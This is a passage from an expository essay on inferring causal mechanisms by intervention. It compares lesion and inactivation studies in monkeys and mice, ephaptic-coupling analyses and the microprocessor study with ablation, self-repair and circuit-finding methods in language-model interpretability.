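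*Choice probability* measures how well a neuron's firing predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus is the same. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Sensitivity is how strongly the choices depend on the motion.

| | LIP | MT |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 21 | 6 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 3.7% (not significant) | 68.5% |

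Silencing LIP, the area that better predicted the decision, had far less effect than silencing the other area. The drug did affect LIP, since on the same days it made the monkeys less likely to choose targets on the opposite side in a task where they could pick either target. Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation, but found no sign that performance changed during a session or from one session to the next. In six more sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, to make the other hemisphere less useful, and again saw no clear effect.

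Six years later, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) reported the missing effect in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier study had, in four monkeys, and followed the animals' choices trial by trial. During the first 100 trials, the monkeys were biased against the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got only about 60% of trials right when the correct target was on that side, compared with 80 to 100% when it was on the other. The bias had nearly vanished by 500 trials, although LIP was still silent. It also weakened over successive sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

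Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the 2016 experiment silenced only some of the relevant neurons, which would have weakened the effect and sped up compensation. They add that the moving elements in its stimulus were very conspicuous, so the monkeys may have had little need to accumulate evidence over time. Both explanations are plausible, and together they make the 2016 null result poor evidence that LIP's activity is a byproduct.

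But they don't show that LIP weighs the evidence. The consistent effect was a bias towards one side, while changes in sensitivity varied between animals. A monkey that paid less attention to one side of space could show the same bias even if LIP played no part in judging motion.

The recovery also has two possible explanations. Another area may have learned to take over LIP's function, as Jeurissen and colleagues propose. Or losing input from LIP may have disturbed other areas, as losing Nif disturbed HVC, and these areas then readjusted. The weaker bias in later sessions fits learning better, because LIP worked normally on the days in between. A direct test would be to silence LIP and make some monkeys wait before their first trial. If the bias faded during the wait, practice could not explain the fading.

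Brain imaging has identified areas that might compensate. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment that silenced LIP on one side. When monkeys still chose targets on the affected side, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active. These areas may have taken over LIP's role, but their extra activity could also be a byproduct. An experimenter could test this by silencing one of them together with LIP.

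### Removing both copies

Experiments on eye movements have used this approach. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, each have their own connection to the circuits that move the eyes. *Methods matter*, a review of ways to disable brain tissue, reports that animals recover from losing either structure but have lasting deficits if they lose both. Removing h1 and h3 produces the same pattern.

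In mice, the two hemispheres can support each other within a single trial. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied a task in which mice had to wait before moving. During the delay, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) of both hemispheres show activity that predicts the coming movement. According to Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, briefly silencing ALM in one hemisphere displaced its activity, which then quickly returned to its usual pattern. When the researchers silenced ALM in both hemispheres, the activity didn't recover by the end of the delay.

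So each hemisphere can maintain the plan, and the intact one can restore it in the other. Someone who silenced one side early in the delay and measured only the final movement might conclude that ALM doesn't matter. Silencing it just before the movement would leave less time for recovery, so the timing of an intervention can determine whether researchers see an effect.

The other hemisphere may not be the only thing that helps ALM recover. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* reports that ALM's activity also returned quickly after the cerebellum was disturbed, even on both sides. Some parts of the system recover less easily. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that briefly disturbing cerebellar regions linked to ALM erased the difference between the two planned movements in the neurons there, and the effect persisted.

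### Self-repair in language models

Language models can also compensate for missing parts, even though their weights stay fixed. This is called *self-repair*. Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup heads" in GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects. These attention heads became more active when the researchers removed the heads that normally performed the task. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind.

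They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and compared two measures for each layer. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how far that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output should also deprive later layers of the original output.

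Later layers were making up for the loss. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. For ablated middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer had added 1.0 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

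When another attention layer compensates for the ablated one, ablation understates what the original layer was doing. This isn't true of the MLP blocks. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 to the logit and a later MLP block subtracts 0.4 in response. Without the layer, the block has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.6. This counts as 40% self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the layer's role. The intact model gained only 0.6 from the layer, so ablation measures its effect correctly and the direct effect is too high.

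This kind of cancellation seems common in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions were equally long, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

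Some of the self-repair measured in earlier work may therefore be a normal correction that stops when there is nothing left to correct. This can't explain all of it, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads.

### How much of self-repair is a takeover

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, which disturbs a model less than removing a whole layer, and used ordinary text instead of a narrow set of facts. They defined

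self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head had contributed 0.5 and the logit fell by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3.

They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and erratic. When a single head was ablated, the repair could be near zero on one token and larger than the lost effect on another. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by assuming that every ablation understates a head's importance by the same fraction.

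Part of the effect, possibly 30%, came from *LayerNorm*, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scaling factor before the removal and S′ the factor after it,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the right answer's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost two fifths of the 0.5 drop, even though no other head or MLP block has changed what it does.

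The definition of self-repair also combines compensation and damage into one number. If removing a head makes a backup add 0.3 to the logit but makes another component contribute 0.3 less, the measured self-repair is zero. Rushing and Nanda mention the second effect as "downstream breakage" but didn't study it. To separate the two, a researcher has to measure the change in each later component, as McGrath and colleagues did for whole layers.

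### Causes that single ablations miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates these findings to an old problem in philosophy. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, philosophers call this *overdetermination*. If one rock arrives first and the other would have broken the bottle a moment later, they call it *preemption*, and backup heads are an example of this.

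The earlier network that outputs the larger of its two units is overdetermined when both units are +1, because changing either one alone has no effect. Mueller recommends also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, which works in that network. But this wouldn't find the backup unit h3, which has no influence until h1 is gone. To find such units, Mueller suggests removing the components already known to matter and checking whether others then affect the output.

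Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the first cause in cases of preemption. That is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup compensates for 70% of the lost effect, the remaining 30% may be detectable, but h1 has a perfect backup, so zeroing it has no visible effect.

Testing every combination of components isn't practical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that similar components usually add to one another's effects, so each should have at least a small effect alone. The risk of missing important components may be greatest when researchers discard every component whose effect falls below a threshold, since components with small individual effects can together produce most of the behavior.

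### Activations outside their normal range

The damage from an intervention often comes from the value it inserts. Zeroing is especially likely to cause damage, as the comparison of replacement values for ablation showed, but values from real inputs can cause it too. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it most supported the right answer. Zeroing the head reduced the LayerNorm scaling factor on all of these tokens, mean ablation did so on 98.75%, and resampling on 90.66%. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer, so a researcher who relied on zeroing might conclude that the head had been lowering the logit.

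A fair intervention can produce combinations of activations that never occur in ordinary runs. In the backup network, h1 and h3 always agree, so reversing h1 alone creates such a combination, yet this test correctly identifies h1 as the unit in use. Any experiment that separates two signals that normally agree has to break the agreement. The dispute over trained directions in GPT-2 is difficult because an unusual combination of activations can either reveal an existing route or create a new one.

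It is better to keep each signal within its normal range and check whether the result depends on the particular replacement. If zeroing an attention head's output, replacing it with its mean and copying in several natural values all impair the same behaviour, one strange value is unlikely to be responsible. Researchers should also measure behaviours that the intervention ought to leave intact. After a drug silenced MT, moving the pattern out of the affected part of the visual field restored the monkeys' performance, which showed that they weren't just drowsy or distracted.

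Compensation can also lead researchers to push activations out of their normal range. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction between layers helps explain why steering often needs very strong pushes. If the next layer cancels part of a normal-sized push, the researcher may see little effect and keep increasing the strength until the model responds to a value it would never produce itself.

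### A null result about correctness

Both errors matter for a recent claim about what different language models have in common. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 models up to 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They trained a linear probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then tested the probe on other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. By this measure, the models seem to share a little information about correctness.

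Usama and Chang tested whether the models used the information about correctness by projecting out the directions that best predicted it at one layer of each model. Only 1.5% of answers changed, and they called the information "epiphenomenal". But this test covered only the five problems that all 14 models in the main group had solved. That makes at most 70 answers, and 1.5% of 70 is about one. They then repeated the test in eight models, using 60 to 100 problems per model that at least 10 of the 14 had solved. On average, 5.5% of answers changed, which they describe as a small but consistent causal contribution.

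The larger test is more useful, but it still doesn't show that the signal is a byproduct. As with the Eiffel Tower swap, counting changed answers misses any effect too small to change which answer the model ranks first, and on problems that most models solve, the right answer probably scores far above the others.

The models could also have compensated for the ablation. It was at a single layer, so later layers may have recovered the information, as BERT's did with parts of speech. A new probe trained after the ablation could have shown whether any of the information remained. It would also help to compare the result with removing random directions, because if that changes around 5% of answers too, even the small causal contribution is doubtful.

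Perhaps the biggest difficulty is choosing which behaviour to measure. A signal that predicts whether a model will be right doesn't necessarily help it choose an answer. The signal could reflect how hard the problem is, and the model might use it to regulate how confident it sounds or whether it checks its work. Removing the signal could then change those behaviours without changing any answers.

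Usama and Chang also zeroed single attention heads, testing each model on 30 problems it had answered correctly. Zeroing the most influential head changed 63% of answers in one Qwen model and 20% in both a Gemma and a Llama model. Because zeroing a head removes everything it carries and may disturb later layers, these effects don't show that the models use information about correctness. Usama and Chang attribute them to the general importance of the heads.

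These results support the narrower conclusion that removing a few particular directions at one layer rarely changes answers to fairly easy problems. A stronger test would work at several layers at once, swapping the component along those directions between problems the model gets right and problems it gets wrong, and would measure the model's confidence as well as its answers.

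## Simulations and test systems whose workings are known

Researchers use simulations in two ways to find out whether a system uses a signal. They can build one model with the disputed signal and one without it, and check which better matches the recordings. They can also test a method, such as lesions or activation patching, on an artificial system they already understand, to see whether the method gives the right answer.

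Simulations are useful in the dispute over the brain's electric fields because researchers can switch off a simulated field without directly altering the simulated neurons. This test shows whether the model uses its field, but not whether the brain does. A model's good fit to brain recordings is only partial evidence that the brain works the same way, because models with different causal mechanisms can produce the same recordings.

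### Two columns joined only by a field

Rebollo and colleagues built a model to accompany their experiments on cut slices of cortex. Each simulated column had excitatory and inhibitory neurons, joined by synapses, and alternated between Up and Down states. Only the electric field linked the columns. The researchers estimated the strength of this link from the voltage gradient they had measured in the slices.

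As in the slices, when they triggered Up states in one column, the other column's rhythm sped up or slowed down to follow, without matching exactly. The effect vanished when they reversed the sign of the coupling to imitate a slice turned upside down. So a field of the measured size, amplified by the synapses within each column, could account for the change in rhythm. But the researchers didn't try to reproduce the 17-second delay, the observation that best fits a rival explanation such as a build-up of potassium.

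They also simulated larger groups of columns, driving the outer ones together and leaving the central one free. On an index where 1 means perfect synchrony, the central column scored 0.24 with two neighbours in a row and 0.38 with six neighbours around it. They predict that fields matter more in the intact cortex, which is a sheet, than in a slice. However, these simulated columns had no synapses between them. Real neighbouring columns have many, which may already synchronise them, so the field may add little. A more informative simulation would include both synapses and fields, and compare runs with the field on and off.

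*Realistic modeling of mesoscopic ephaptic coupling in the human brain* calculates the electric fields that patches of human cortex should produce, using anatomy from brain scans. The calculated fields are about as strong as those from stimulation through the scalp, and the paper describes them as "possibly able to modulate neuronal activity". The caution is appropriate because the model doesn't simulate any firing.

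### Fitting a field to recordings from monkeys

Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, argued that electric fields guide neurons in living animals. They reanalysed recordings from two monkeys that had to remember one of six locations for 750 milliseconds and then look at it. Each monkey had 32 electrodes in the frontal eye field and 32 in the supplementary eye field, two connected areas that help control eye movements.

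They compared two models of the activity in each area:

dV/dt = −V/τ + K∗f(V) + U

dV/dt = −V/τ + K∗f(V + Vₑ) + U

Here V is the neurons' average membrane voltage at each place, τ sets how fast V decays, K describes the connections between places, f converts voltage into firing, and U is random input. The second model adds Vₑ, the voltage just outside the cells, so the field can influence firing.

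The model with the field fitted better for four of the six locations in the frontal eye field and two of the six in the supplementary eye field. Pinotsis and Miller suspect that it failed elsewhere because it predicted very large field effects there, up to 600%, while their equations hold only for small ones. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and it has to account for half of them.

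Where the model with the field fits better, the field term could be improving the fit by partly replacing real synapses that the first model left out. The voltage outside the cells at one place depends on activity nearby, so adding it to the model is a lot like adding connections between neighbours. The first model explained only about 40% of the variance, so it probably left out a good deal.

### What Granger causality measures

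Pinotsis and Miller's other argument uses Granger causality, the measure of prediction that researchers also applied to gamma and beta rhythms. If the variance of the error in predicting a signal B is σ²_B using only B's past, and σ²_AB using the past of both B and another signal, A, then

F(A→B) = ln(σ²_B / σ²_AB)

If A doesn't help, F is 0. If adding A cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, F is about 1.4.

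This calculation doesn't involve changing A, so a third factor that affects both signals can produce a positive result. *Robust point-process Granger causality analysis in presence of exogenous temporal modulations* demonstrates this with two unconnected simulated neurons that tended to respond strongly on the same trials. A method that didn't account for this shared variation found a link between them.

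The usual calculation also needs a delay between cause and effect, but fields spread at close to the speed of light, so Pinotsis and Miller used position along a line of electrodes instead of time. They took a snapshot of activity and field along the line, moved from one end to the other, and tested whether the field at the electrodes already passed helped to predict activity at the next one. For one remembered location in the frontal eye field, the average strength was 7.83 from field to activity and 0.04 from activity to field. They concluded that the field drives the neurons.

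A field that affects nothing could produce the same asymmetry, because the field at each place is a blurred sum of the activity around it. Suppose the activity a at each place is random, with variance 1, and unrelated to the activity anywhere else. Let the field at place s be

e_s = a_s + a_(s+1)

Earlier activity doesn't help to predict a_(s+1), so the error variance is 1. Adding the field as a predictor reduces it to zero, because subtracting a_s from e_s gives a_(s+1) exactly, so F is infinite. In the other direction, predicting the next field value from the last one leaves an error variance of 1.5. Adding the last activity value reduces it to 1, so F is only about 0.4. The analysis strongly favours the field as the cause, although the field has no influence in this example.

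The example is close to what Pinotsis and Miller did. They fitted their model without field effects to the recordings, then calculated the field from the model's activity. They did this to avoid assuming what they wanted to show, but it means that any information in the field values about the next place came from the activity. Pinotsis and Miller compare their method to finding underground minerals from gravity measurements. The comparison is a good one, but it counts against their conclusion, because gravity measurements can show where minerals are even though gravity didn't put them there.

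They also found that the field was more stable than the activity. We would expect this of a sum over many neurons, because independent fluctuations partly cancel.

The Picower Institute at MIT, where Miller works, describes a later study in which the pair analysed single trials and again found a much stronger influence from field to activity than the reverse. That study also relied on Granger causality and calculated fields. Hunt and MacIver nevertheless credit the 2023 paper with demonstrating that ephaptic coupling has a causal role in forming memory networks. Demonstrating that would require changing the field in a monkey's cortex during the delay, perhaps with a version of Durand's field clamp, and seeing whether the monkey forgets the location.

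### Networks built from oscillators

Simulations can also test whether a rhythm would be useful. Effenberger and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, trained networks in which every unit was a damped oscillator, like a weight on a spring that gradually comes to rest. On standard pattern-recognition tasks, these networks learned faster, were less affected by noise and needed fewer parameters than networks without oscillating units.

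This is good evidence that rhythms can help a network compute. It doesn't show that brains use them, because a brain might oscillate for other reasons and compute in another way. The rhythm itself also may not have produced the advantage. An oscillator stores two numbers, its position and its speed, so each unit has more memory than a simple unit that stores one. A stricter test would disturb the timing of the oscillations in a trained network while preserving the overall level of activity, and measure how many more mistakes the network makes.

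### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran an Atari games console in a nearly identical version. Engineers fully understand the chip, which has 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks every transistor, and treated starting up each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as a behaviour.

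| Analysis | What it found | What the chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types | All the transistors are of one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and the rest stopped only some games | No transistor is specialised for a game |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors' switching depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
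| Average activity of a region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are byproducts |
| Granger causality between regions | Some correct influences, such as from the registers (small stores of data) to the accumulator | The accumulator also affects the registers, which the analysis missed for Pitfall |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that followed the clock and the switch between reading and writing | The chip does use both signals |

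The rhythms are the clearest case of structure that the chip doesn't use. Jonas and Kording calculated them by adding up the switching in a region and smoothing the result, much as an electrode blurs the activity around it. No transistor in the simulation receives this average, so it can't affect anything. The tuning to brightness is a similar case, which Jonas and Kording think probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

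The lesions went wrong in another way, because they correctly identified parts that a behaviour needs but led the researcher to label those parts wrongly. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong may be part of a circuit that adds numbers, which the other games happened not to need at that point. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading". The analysis of the clock, by contrast, found a real signal and labelled it correctly, but revealed little about how the chip computes.

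### Replies to the microprocessor study

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that the comparison between brains and chips was "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change with learning, whereas a chip runs different software on fixed hardware. Jonas and Kording had argued that many of the differences should make the chip *easier* to study, since it is small, has no randomness and allows any experiment. Their argument is convincing for the rhythms and the tuning curves, but less so for Sejnowski's point about specialisation, because we would expect a search for parts devoted to one behaviour to fail in a general-purpose chip.

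Others thought the chip needed better experiments. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Tyler Benster suggests setting the state of a small circuit and reading its output. A researcher who did this to an adder would soon notice that 2 and 3 always gave 5. This method is closer to activation patching than to anything Jonas and Kording tried. As Benster acknowledges, the researcher has to know where the circuit begins and ends, and nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules as neatly as a chip does.

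Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, criticized the practice of removing one part at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. Without that connection, the neuron may have kept sending misleading signals to the rest of the network, which removing the whole neuron would have prevented.

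They then removed parts in many combinations and calculated each part's *Shapley value*. They started with every part removed, restored the parts one by one in a random order, and recorded how much the score changed when each part returned. A part's Shapley value is its average change in score over many such orders. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential.

Lesioning units in combination finds parts that single lesions miss, but it doesn't show what the intact network uses. In the earlier network, h3 takes over only when h1 is silent. Either unit alone gives the right output, so whichever one the researcher restores first gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each unit has a Shapley value of one half. But reversing h3 in the intact network doesn't change the output, which shows that h3 has no effect in normal running.

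### Transformers with a known circuit

Interpretability researchers can build their own test systems. The tool *Tracr* converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows exactly which algorithm the transformer follows. But these transformers are very different from trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share a direction. A method that works on them might still fail on an ordinary model.

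In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to contain known circuits. They chose an algorithm and assigned each of its steps to a part of the network. During training, they made the same swap in the algorithm and in the network, and penalised the network if its answer differed from the algorithm's. Parts outside the intended circuit could still affect the output, so they also swapped the activations of those parts and penalised any change in the answer. The collection has 86 models, including one with a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2.

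They tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models and scored each method by how well it separated the circuit's connections from the rest.

- ACDC did significantly better than three of the other methods.
- Attribution patching with a single gradient did poorly.
- Attribution patching with gradients averaged over several points did about as well as ACDC.
- Subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can remove, did worse than ACDC. If we picked a random score from each, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, using circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between the two.

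These rankings may not carry over to other models. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their models, which would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The gradients may be small because the models were trained until every swap gave the right answer. On the known circuit in the MIB benchmark, patching every connection did worse than a random ranking. The InterpBench models are tiny, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models are most useful for ruling methods out, since a method that can't find the circuit in them is unlikely to find one in a large language model.

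Even in these models, only certain tests confirm the "known" circuit. Replacing parts outside it with their average doesn't affect the output, but setting them to zero sometimes does. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that either the circuits are not entirely correct or zero ablation is unreliable. Both could be true. The training penalised a part outside the circuit only if its *variation* changed the answer, so the network could still depend on that part's constant value.

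### Networks with nothing to find

A network with random weights is an even simpler test system, because it hasn't learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests.

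The paper reports a similar result for a randomly initialised BERT. A probe on its activations predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, even though the network itself had never been trained. The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised copies of a network and reporting a finding only if the real network clearly outperforms them. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because a network no better than its copies would have only a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of scoring higher than all of them.

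Repeating an analysis on random networks identifies findings that don't depend on training. It can't show which of two explanations is right when both fit the trained network and neither fits the random ones.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how often this happens. They used networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation and put each one through the usual causal tests. More than one candidate passed at every stage:

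- Several different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with no errors.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations, meaning accounts of what each of its parts computes.
- Several algorithms matched the network perfectly when the researchers swapped their variables.
- A single algorithm matched equally well in several different parts of the activation space.

The three-unit network from the dispute over trained directions illustrates the last result. Swapping h3 gives exactly the output that the algorithm "copy the input" requires, and so does swapping along the direction halfway between the two useless units.

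Some of these differences are only a matter of naming, and no experiment could detect them. Suppose a unit is high when both inputs are on and low otherwise. The unit computes "both are on" if we call a high value "true", and "at least one is off" if we call it "false".

Other differences between circuits are more serious because they lead to different predictions. Suppose h1 and h2 both copy an input of +1 or −1, and the output is the sign of h1 + h2, or 0 if the sum is 0. If we set either unit to its average of zero, the other still gives the right output every time. So there are two perfectly faithful circuits of one unit each, and preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose between them. But if h1 were the whole mechanism, reversing h2 would do nothing, when it actually changes the output to 0.

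*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a test called *causal scrubbing* that would catch this mistake. The researcher replaces each activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. An explanation that mentions only h1 implies that h2 can come from any input, so she copies h2 from a run with the opposite input, and the output changes to 0. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise recommends more varied interventions when several routes can each produce the behaviour. But it notes that two incompatible explanations could both score perfectly on swaps.

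We don't know how far these results apply to large models, because nobody can list every explanation of one. A larger network has far more possible explanations, but it also has to handle more varied inputs, which could rule out many of them. Some evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in testing a circuit's faithfulness, and concludes that evidence about circuits isn't robust to reasonable changes in the analysis.

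### Whether there is such a thing as the mechanism

A circuit that passes a researcher's tests is *a* mechanism that could account for the results. To call it *the* mechanism, she needs separate evidence that no incompatible explanation would also have passed. Joshi and colleagues note that the original work on GPT-2's indirect-object circuit never stated that the circuit included every causal route. *Understanding AI from the Inside* estimates that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, so other mechanisms could account for the rest.

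The ambiguity matters less if we only want to know whether the network uses a particular signal. In the network that outputs a sign, reversing either unit changes the output, so we can tell that the network uses both without choosing between the two circuits.

Some researchers don't think that a unique mechanism is the right goal. They take the pragmatic view that an explanation is a simplified model of the network, and is good enough if it correctly predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Two explanations that always make the same predictions are then equally good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely agrees, but adds that researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. Once they have fixed these, which explanations do best is an objective matter, and if several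 tie, they should report them all.

Someone who believes that every network follows one true algorithm can accept most of this, since they also need evidence that favours that algorithm over its rivals. The disagreement matters most when people rely on an explanation outside the conditions in which they tested it. For example, a developer who uses the circuit containing h1 alone will always predict correctly if she only ever sets h2 to zero, but she will predict wrongly if she later retrains the network in a way that reverses h2.
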